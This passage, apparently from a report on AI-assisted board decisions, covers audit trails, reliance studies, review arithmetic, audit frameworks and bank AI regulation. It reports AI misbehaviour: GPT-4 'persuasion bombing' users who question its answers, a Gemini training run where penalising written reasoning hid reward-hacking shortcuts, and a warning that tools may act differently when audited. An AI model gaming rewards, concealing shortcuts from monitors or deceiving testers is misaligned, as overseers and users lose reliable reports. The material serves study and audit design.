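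For the manufacturer, an audit trail mostly saves time. A trail to the right page might cut a three-hour check to twenty minutes, and a list of rejected evidence helps reveal omissions. However, an output with a complete trail can still be wrong.

### Why questioning the tool is a poor check

A director who doubts a claim may ask the tool whether it is sure. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied similar checks by consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and focused on 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, so the 72 were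 apparently a subset.

When consultants questioned its answer, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them it was making an effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. One reply apologised for the confusion and suggested that the user had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgement.

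The conversations seem to come from a 2023 experiment with more than 750 consultants (BCG Henderson Institute, 2023). Those who used GPT-4 for business problem solving performed 23% worse than those who worked without it. The institute found that even participants who had been warned that the tool could be wrong did not challenge its output.

Downes (2026), a writer on learning technology, criticises the persuasion study for using a 2023 model and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. Downes also argues that GPT-4 defended its answers when asked to validate them, as people do. The study also seems to have observed conversations without assigning consultants to different ways of checking, so consultants may have questioned GPT-4 harder because it kept defending its answers, as well as the reverse.

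GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the study cannot show how often a current one would defend a wrong answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which newer AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. The experiments did not test what a model does when someone checks its work, but they suggest that a long, detailed reply can be convincing whether or not it is right.

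A sycophantic tool can do the opposite and abandon a correct answer because the user seems unhappy with it. In either case, the tool's reply to a challenge is poor evidence of whether the claim is true. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, recommend checking important work in a separate session, with a second model or with a designated verifier. The researchers in Walsh's account also suggest using separate "judge agents" to criticise the output, though these may make the same mistakes as the first model. For a fact in the memo, checking the contract itself is better than any of these methods.

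### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and some products show users all or part of it. An auditor who reads this text may not learn how the tool reached its recommendation, because the text is itself an output of the model. Training can change what the text mentions without changing the model's behavior to match.

Google disclosed an example of this alongside its post on a new model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Developers train models by rewarding successful work, but models sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as passing an automatic test without doing the task. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

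*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

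In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. The run was small, did not produce a model that Google sells, and involved shortcuts on training tasks, not board papers. Even at the end, almost two-thirds of the shortcuts were mentioned in the model's reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading for signs of problems. If it shows that the tool could not open a file and estimated the figure, a checker should look at that figure first. The absence of any such mention is little evidence that the output is sound.

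Records made by ordinary software are better evidence of what a model did than the model's own description. If the model reports that it compared the draft accounts with the signed version, an auditor can check the system's log to see whether it opened both files.

### Testing the recommendation

Auditors can test what the recommendation depends on by changing the inputs. Suppose the tool gives merger savings as the main reason to buy. The auditors can run it again on a copy of the documents edited to support savings of only $5 million. If it still recommends paying $400 million, its stated reason probably did not determine the recommendation.

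The financial controller should also test whether the case for buying still holds under realistic changes to its assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer's finance staff value the rival at $250 million without savings, and each $1 million of annual savings at $5 million. At a price of $400 million, the purchase then needs savings of $30 million a year to break even. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, then of combining two corrections.

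| Assumption | Value of the rival | Compared with the $400 million price |
|---|---|---|
| As in the memo, with savings of $32 million | $410 million | $10 million above |
| Warehouse saving counted once | $385 million | $15 million below |
| Early bookings removed, with value falling in line with revenue | $396 million | $4 million below |
| Savings start a year late, at a 10% discount rate | $395 million | $5 million below |
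| Largest customer leaves, removing $40 million of value | $370 million | $30 million below |
| Warehouse counted once and early bookings removed | $371 million | $29 million below |

Any one of the changes in the table is enough to reverse the recommendation at this price. The two corrections in the last row replace false figures with true ones and add no pessimistic assumptions. With those corrections, the manufacturer could justify paying about $371 million, so the board may want to negotiate before it considers walking away. The 70% forecast also has to change, because with a best estimate of $27 million, the chance of saving more than $30 million is probably below half.

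The savings total was one of the 15 material claims, so under the manufacturer's requirement the deal team must withdraw the memo and check all 120 claims before any vote.

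## Organising human judgement around the tool

The deal team's corrected memo recommends buying the rival for no more than about $371 million. The directors can now rely on the facts, but they still have to judge the forecast and the recommendation, which they can't check against a source.

### How to measure reliance

Appropriate reliance on a tool means avoiding both over-reliance, which is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. How often people agree with the tool does not measure appropriate reliance, because they may be agreeing with its errors or may have reached the same answers without it.

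Most experiments therefore record people's answers before and after they see the tool's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the tool's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a number towards it. Suppose the finance director first estimates savings of $26 million, reads $32 million in the original memo and settles on $31 million. The director has moved $5 million across a $6 million gap, so the weight of advice is 83%. The correct total was $27 million, so the advice made the estimate worse, but the weight of advice does not measure accuracy.

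Two other measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, take account of whether the person or the tool was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, and about ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used them. Suppose a company lawyer answers 100 yes-or-no questions about old contracts, then sees the tool's answers and may change any of the original answers. In 20 cases the lawyer was wrong at first and the tool was right, and the lawyer switched in 14 of them, so relative AI reliance is 70%. In ten cases the lawyer was right at first and the tool was wrong, and the lawyer kept the right answer in six, so relative self-reliance is 60%. The lawyer and the tool agreed from the start in the other 70 cases, so those cases don't show whether the lawyer relied on the tool.

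### When review improves the result

A company deciding whether to pay for human review needs to know how many of the tool's errors the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct answers the reviewer overturns. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls these corrective and detrimental overrides.

Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but also overturns 10% of its correct answers. The reviewer turns 0.6 × 15 = 9 wrong answers into right ones and 0.1 × 85 = 8.5 right answers into wrong ones. This leaves 85 + 9 − 8.5 = 85.5 correct answers, a gain of 0.5 from 100 reviews.

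In general, if the tool's accuracy is a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share d of its correct answers, accuracy after review is

a + (1 − a)c − ad.

This is higher than a only when a is below c/(c + d). For this reviewer the limit is 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%. If the tool is more accurate than that, the review lowers accuracy. The table shows the effect of changing one of the reviewer's habits.

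| Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Right after review, from 85 | Review does harm if the tool's accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 85.5 | 85.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 88.5 | 88.9% |
| 60% | 5% | 89.75 | 92.3% |
| 60% | 15% | 81.25 | 80.0% |

Halving the number of correct answers that reviewers overrule helps more than catching a third more errors, because the tool is right far more often than it is wrong. This is fairly easy for factual claims, since a reviewer who checks the source document, such as a contract, before overruling the tool will seldom reject a correct answer. It is harder for forecasts, because no document can confirm them in advance.

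The arithmetic also treats all mistakes as equally costly. Suppose the 100 cases were recommendations to buy, and each bad purchase lost $100 million while each missed good purchase cost $10 million. The same reviewer would then prevent $900 million in losses and forgo $85 million in gains. A board might accept many wrongful rejections on those terms.

Real reviewers may do worse than this invented one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others confidently but wrongly. Those who consulted it rejected only 20.2% of its wrong answers, and they also rejected 7.3% of its right ones. At those rates, review would lower a tool's score from 85 to about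 82, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. People with the assistant were also more confident, at 77% against 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Most boards would take more care than these volunteers, but they would also face harder questions.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large difference. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the combination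 did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

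Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The results also varied so much between experiments that the averages can't be used to predict the result in a particular boardroom.

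*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives the full account of the 2023 BCG trial mentioned earlier, the best-known experiment on business professionals, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

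The other consultants used interviews and financial data to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had chosen this task because it was beyond GPT-4. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. Graders who did not know the answer rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

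Current models are far better than GPT-4 and may well solve that case. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. The consultants could not easily see where it lay, even in work they knew well. The boundary has since moved, but it is probably still hard to locate.

### Three hundred executives and one share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the design. Everyone saw a chart of recent share prices for the AI chip maker Nvidia and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to each other. Everyone then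 forecast again.

The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while discussion had improved accuracy.

The change in optimism is fairly solid evidence because it is an average over many people whom the researchers assigned at random. The result on accuracy is much weaker because all three hundred forecasts were for the same share in the same month, which makes them a single test of which group was right. Suppose the executives had started at $130, and ended at about $135 after using ChatGPT and $128 after discussion. The discussion group would be more accurate if the price finished at $120, but the ChatGPT group would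 be more accurate if it finished at $145.

The version of ChatGPT used in the experiment also had no current market data. No participants combined ChatGPT with discussion, and none took more time to think alone. The researchers' possible explanations include ChatGPT's reliance on past trends and executives' deference to its detailed answers, but the experiment did not test them separately. Overconfidence also predates AI. In the earlier survey of finance chiefs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, ranges meant to contain the market's return 80% of the time did so only 36% of the time.

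### Why experience may not correct over-reliance

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

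An acquiring board is like the people without feedback, because it may wait three years to learn whether the deal produced the expected savings. By then the vendor will have replaced the model several times.

Having an AI answer at hand also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using film trivia that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Because the researchers chose questions on which the AI would fail, the results don't show how much harm AI does in ordinary use. The results do suggest that a board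 given a precise figure is less likely to conclude that the evidence is inconclusive.

Under-reliance is also common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found it more often than over-reliance, and gives the example of judges who ignored helpful recommendations on bail. Telling directors only to be sceptical could therefore make their decisions worse, by leading them to overturn more of the tool's correct answers.

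### Which remedies work

Directors can write down their own view before they see the tool's. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who disagreed with an AI on a puzzle adopted its answer 82% of the time when they had little confidence in their own, and 36% of the time when they had a lot. That analysis covered only 27 people, and confident people can be wrong.

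The executives forecasting Nvidia's share price wrote down their views and still moved towards ChatGPT's optimistic answers, so writing a view down isn't enough to prevent the tool from swaying people. Written views do give the board a record of who changed their mind and by how much.

Delaying the recommendation has more direct support. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon product descriptions, customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had similar influence in either position. Choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from buying a company, but the delay is easy to arrange. The manufacturer could send its directors the key contracts and accounts on Monday, collect each director's maximum price on Wednesday, and release the recommendation on Thursday.

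Showing users the tool's confidence has had mixed results. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence helped people follow the tool when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict and confidence together. Showing confidence can help only if the tool is well calibrated, which the manufacturer should have tested beforehand.

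Explanations have not worked much better. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Raees and Papangelis report that several common kinds had no effect. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this may only be because they lead people to follow a good tool more often. In that case, they would also lead people to follow a bad tool more often.

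A second tool that argues against the deal seems promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing people two opposing answers appeared to reduce the over-reliance that a single full answer caused. Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions among the methods that helped. The second tool may share the first one's mistakes, so a weak case against the deal is not evidence that the deal is good.

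Training probably has to include practice with known answers. The introduction to prompts at BCG did not help on the difficult task and may have lowered scores from 70.6% to 60%, though that difference could be chance. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who received a small payment for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed slightly more of its right ones. Even so, if such reviewers checked a tool that is right in 85 of 100 cases, about 84.7 of the final answers would be right. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more, but the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback accounts for much of the improvement. The manufacturer's directors could practise on 30 claims from an old memo, ten of them false,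 and see their scores.

Expertise gives only limited protection against an AI tool's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%.

An experiment with 180 people in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reduced over-reliance on AI by changing participants' incentives, but badly designed incentives can make decisions worse.

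The manufacturer could also divide the work instead of asking people to approve or reject a finished answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the model was right but did not help when it was wrong. Giving people parts of the problem to solve, without the model's answers, did not have this uneven effect. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also associates divided work with better results, although it can't show that the division caused them. For the acquisition, the tool could find the contract terms while plant managers estimate the savings without seeing the tool's total.

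### Groups that share a tool

Several directors are a better safeguard than one only if they notice different things. Suppose each of five directors has a 40% chance of spotting a serious flaw in the case for buying. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. If all five read the same AI summary and it omits the flaw, that chance may be close to zero.

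A shared tool can also push everyone's proposals in the same direction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which managers suggested how to deal with drivers who were not using a tracking app. Managers who consulted ChatGPT first were about twice as likely to propose controls such as punishments and extra cameras. Directors who privately ask the same model for advice may arrive at the meeting in agreement and mistake this for independent support.

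A tool can bring out what members of a group know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each person had some facts about the candidates that the others lacked, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. Some groups had a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The model had no information about which candidate was best.

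Fifteen of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate without the model, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups that received its messages together also shared an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, instead of 1.7.

The measure counted only unanimous choices, and the model made groups much more likely to agree, so part of the gain may come from groups becoming unanimous on choices that most members would have made anyway. The experiment tested the three kinds of message together and did not compare the model with a human chair. Still, a board has a similar problem, because each director may know something about the company that is not in the data room.

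A critic can make dissent easier. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of one group said an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Its effect on decisions was subtle, and the researchers suggest that too much criticism could tire a group and damage its discussions. The manufacturer could name one director to argue against buying and let them use a tool to prepare the case. The director can then press a point the others could easily dismiss if it came only from software.

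Each director should record a maximum price before the discussion begins. If the first speaker names $400 million, the others may adjust their figures before anyone learns what they originally thought.

### Whether strong models make review a formality

As tools improve, reviewers become more likely to reduce accuracy, because fewer of the answers they change are wrong. The reviewer who raised the score from 85 to 85.5 would lower a tool that is right 95% of the time to 88.5%. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of correct answers to improve accuracy. Sensible reviewers would therefore approve almost everything, and the company would be paying for reviews that change very little. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where AI was better than people, which supports this argument.

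Some work doesn't need a person to check every answer the tool gives. If the tool reads contract dates better than the company's lawyers, and the lawyers have only the same page to go by, the company should stop having them second-guess every date. It could instead check a sample, along with every date that is a material claim.

But people do not always worsen the results of a stronger tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking whether cases met the requirements for a court ruling against a defendant who had not responded. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using it caught most of its mistakes and seem to have done better than the AI alone on most requirements.

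A reviewer is more useful with information that the tool lacks. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the value of combining human and AI judgement depends on how much their information overlaps and how badly people misuse the AI's advice. Directors add little if they have read only the tool's summary, but they may add a great deal by phoning the rival's largest customer, however good the tool is.

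A tool can be highly accurate on separate questions and still get a whole piece of work wrong, as the Harvey legal tests showed. The decision to buy depends on how much risk the company wants to take, which the directors have to decide themselves. Company law may require them to exercise independent judgement. A reviewer who has no real power to object may still get the blame.

The manufacturer can test whether its review is a formality by planting errors in a copy of an old memo and having the reviewers check it without knowing which claims are false. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 45% and 74%. If they catch six of ten, the range widens to between 26% and 88%. Counting the correct claims they reject gives the other number in the formula. If the review lowers accuracy, the company can give the reviewers more time and access to the sources,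 or move them to work where they know more than the tool.

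## Independent audit of the tool and its use

The manufacturer found the double-counted warehouse because its financial controller rebuilt one set of figures in one memo. Suppose the company now wants to use the tool for other decisions, such as where to build a factory and whom to shortlist as finance director. It needs to know whether the tool still performs as it did in the tests, and whether staff still check its output when no $400 million purchase is at stake. It can find out both through a system audit, an independent examination of the tool, its records and the way people use it.

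Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance. A tool can be auditable even if nobody can explain the model's inner workings, provided the company has kept the tool's versions, sources and logs. The standards are the manufacturer's written requirements.

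### What the auditor examines

The auditor first compares what people use the tool for with what the company tested it on. If the auditor finds in the logs that a third of last quarter's requests concerned executive pay, the tests on contracts and accounts provide little evidence of how reliable the answers to those requests were. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it.

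The auditor next checks which folders the tool can search, whether they still contain superseded drafts, and when the search software last updated its index. If the last update was in January and the company amended a supply contract in March, the tool may quote the old terms and cite a real page.

The manufacturer's test results apply only to the version of the tool that was tested. If the logs show four model changes in a year and staff repeated the test after only one, some of that year's memos relied on outdated results. A vendor can also change its product without announcing it, so staff should ask the tool the same 50 questions every month and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

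Time records can show whether reviews happen. At three hours each, full checks of 15 material claims take about 45 hours. If two checkers received a memo at noon and signed off all 15 claims by five o'clock, they had at most ten hours of working time, too little for full checks. Approval records can also suggest that a reviewer is missing errors. If the tool's error rate is 1% and errors are independent, there is only about a 0.2% chance that 600 claims contain no errors, so a reviewer who has approved 600 in a row has probably missed at least one error.

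Finally, the auditor compares forecasts with outcomes and uses the logs to check that no forecasts are missing. Suppose the tool gave each of 50 events a 70% chance. The deal team reports on 44 of them, of which 31 happened, or about 70%. If none of the other six happened, the true share is 62%.

### Audit methods from AI research and banking

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google researchers, sets out an internal audit that a developer can carry out before releasing a product. It borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and has five stages:

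1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping:** they identify the people involved and the steps at which the system could fail.
3. **Collecting artifacts:** they gather the documents that development should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and the model's known limits.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
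5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the organisation's principles, and recommend fixes or advise against release.

In the manufacturer's case, mapping would have shown that the model could receive a draft of the accounts instead of the signed version. The auditors would then ask for and test the rules that the search software uses to tell the two apart.

The process suits a developer better than a buyer, who sees only the finished tool. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines how the company building the model manages its development, a model audit tests the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model, including its effects over time. Findings in one layer guide the next. If a model audit shows that the model tends to guess when information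 is missing, the application audit should include questions whose answers are not in the documents.

A product can fail even when each layer looks fine on its own, for example if a vendor connects a good model to poor search software. The manufacturer can audit only the application layer without outside help, since that audit depends on its own documents and staff. For the other two layers, it has to rely mostly on other people's audits. Both papers are proposals, and neither measured whether companies that follow them make fewer mistakes.

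Banks have longer experience of auditing models, mainly statistical ones that estimate losses or prices. Their regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis of a model. According to the Federal Reserve, the people doing it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. The manufacturer's in-house lawyer has the expertise and independence, since the lawyer knows contracts and does not work for the deal team. But the lawyer lacks the standing if the chief executive can send the board a memo over the lawyer's objection without telling the directors about the objection.

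The bank guidance also separates validation from internal audit. Validators test the model. Internal auditors examine whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the company's policies, generally without repeating the tests. The guidance advises banks to look at their models together, because several may share an assumption or a data source. If the manufacturer used one tool to price the rival, choose a factory site and shortlist finance directors, a single flaw could affect all three decisions.

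### Which bank guidance applies in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 American guidance that made "effective challenge" a familiar phrase. The revised guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would cover a statistical model that forecasts a bank's losses, but not the language model that wrote the acquisition memo. The three regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator that supervises national banks.

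In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" to mean what regulators previously called artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

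The OCC framework bases risk more on consequences than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. A board memo is an internal draft, but the manufacturer's tool is still not low-risk, because the memo ranks near the top on two of the factors that Morrison Foerster lists: the consequence of the decision and whether the bank can reverse it.

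British guidance is broader. *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, has been in force since May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its principles, which include independent validation, cover every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it. It mentions AI but not generative AI, though its scope seems wide enough to include it.

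From April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) also requires the same banks to assess their management of stress-test models against these principles. That month Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to ministers about the Bank's plans for safe AI innovation. Financial Institutions News reports that the regulators intend to build on the principles during 2026. In October the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, added examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

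None of this binds a manufacturer, but it can still use the three conditions for effective challenge, which take few resources to apply and don't depend on the kind of model.

### What certificates and assurance reports establish

A vendor may answer questions about its tool by presenting a certificate. The most relevant is probably one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. A certificate means that an outside body examined this system and found that it met the standard. The audit does not establish whether the vendor's products give correct answers.

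A certificate also covers only a stated scope, which might include the division that makes the vendor's customer-service chatbot but not the one that makes the deal tool. The manufacturer should ask for the scope and for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out others.

In an assurance engagement, an accountant or other practitioner examines a particular statement against agreed criteria and gives a conclusion. Suppose the vendor states that it retested its tool after every model change in 2026. Under the main international standard, ISAE 3000, the practitioner can give reasonable assurance, which is a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, and the practitioner concludes only that they found nothing to suggest that the statement is wrong.

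How much a buyer learns from an audit depends on which statement the vendor chose to have checked. If the vendor claims 99% accuracy on a test it wrote itself, an accountant may confirm the score, but the buyer still learns almost nothing about how the tool handles a rival's contracts. The period covered also matters. Some reports cover whether suitable controls existed on one day, while others cover whether they worked over several months, which is much better evidence for a tool that changes often.

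### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with query access can ask the tool questions and read its answers, as the manufacturer's staff did before adopting it. This is enough to measure error rates and to see whether rewording a question changes the recommendation. The auditor can easily miss a rare failure, such as misread dates in contracts longer than 200 pages, unless they happen to test for it.

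*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a thorough audit requires access to a model's internals, meaning the numbers it learned in training and the signals that pass through it as it works. With this access, auditors can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, study what drives an output, and retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. Few corporate buyers will get such access. The vendor of a deal tool often rents its model from an AI developer and has no access to the internals itself.

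Documents and conversations with staff can reveal things that querying the tool would not, such as tests the product failed, complaints from other customers, and who can edit the tool's instructions. If a support engineer mentions that the search software skips very large files, for example, the auditor knows where to look for missed contracts. But documents are often poor. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that missing logs are a major obstacle to audits. For the manufacturer, access to documents and staff is probably still more useful than access to the tool's internals, as long as the auditor checks what people say against the logs. The company has to secure this access in its contract with the vendor.

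An auditor should also consider whether the tool behaves differently during an audit. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could be programmed to deceive testers, as Volkswagen's software was in the emissions scandal of 2015. For instance, a vendor could route a known auditor's requests to a better model. To guard against this, the auditor can take ordinary requests from the company's logs and repeat them through a normal user's account, without telling the vendor when.

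### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Vendors have a reason to refuse access, since the model may be their most valuable asset. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose addressing this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The vendor first publishes a commitment to the approved model, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the model without disclosing it. When the tool produces an output, software rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, which can be summarised as

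C(x, w) = y,

where C is the calculation, x is the input, y is the output and w stands for the secret numbers inside the model. The software then produces a proof that the vendor has a w that matches the commitment and satisfies the equation. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing w.

Such a proof could show that the vendor used the approved model to write the acquisition memo rather than a cheaper substitute, but not that the model performs well. If the search software gave the model the draft accounts, the memo could contain a false revenue figure and the proof would still be valid.

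The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their system on small models for tabular data and an image-recognition model, all far smaller than the models in current deal tools. They cite a less computationally demanding method, based on random checks, that took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, apparently for each fragment of text. At that speed, a memo of 5,000 fragments would take about 31 hours.

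Requiring proofs for only a random sample of outputs also saves money. If a vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, proofs for 60 random requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. But if the vendor used the cheaper model only for the acquisition memo, a 1% sample would have a 99% chance of missing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make most sense when an auditor asks about a particular output, which suits a rare and expensive decision. For now, good logs will help the manufacturer more than proofs will.

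### What to log, and where

The company has to keep what the tool received and produced for the acquisition memo, because an auditor who wants to reconstruct the memo two years later can't rely on running the tool again. The vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model, and even the same version could give a different answer.

| Record | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
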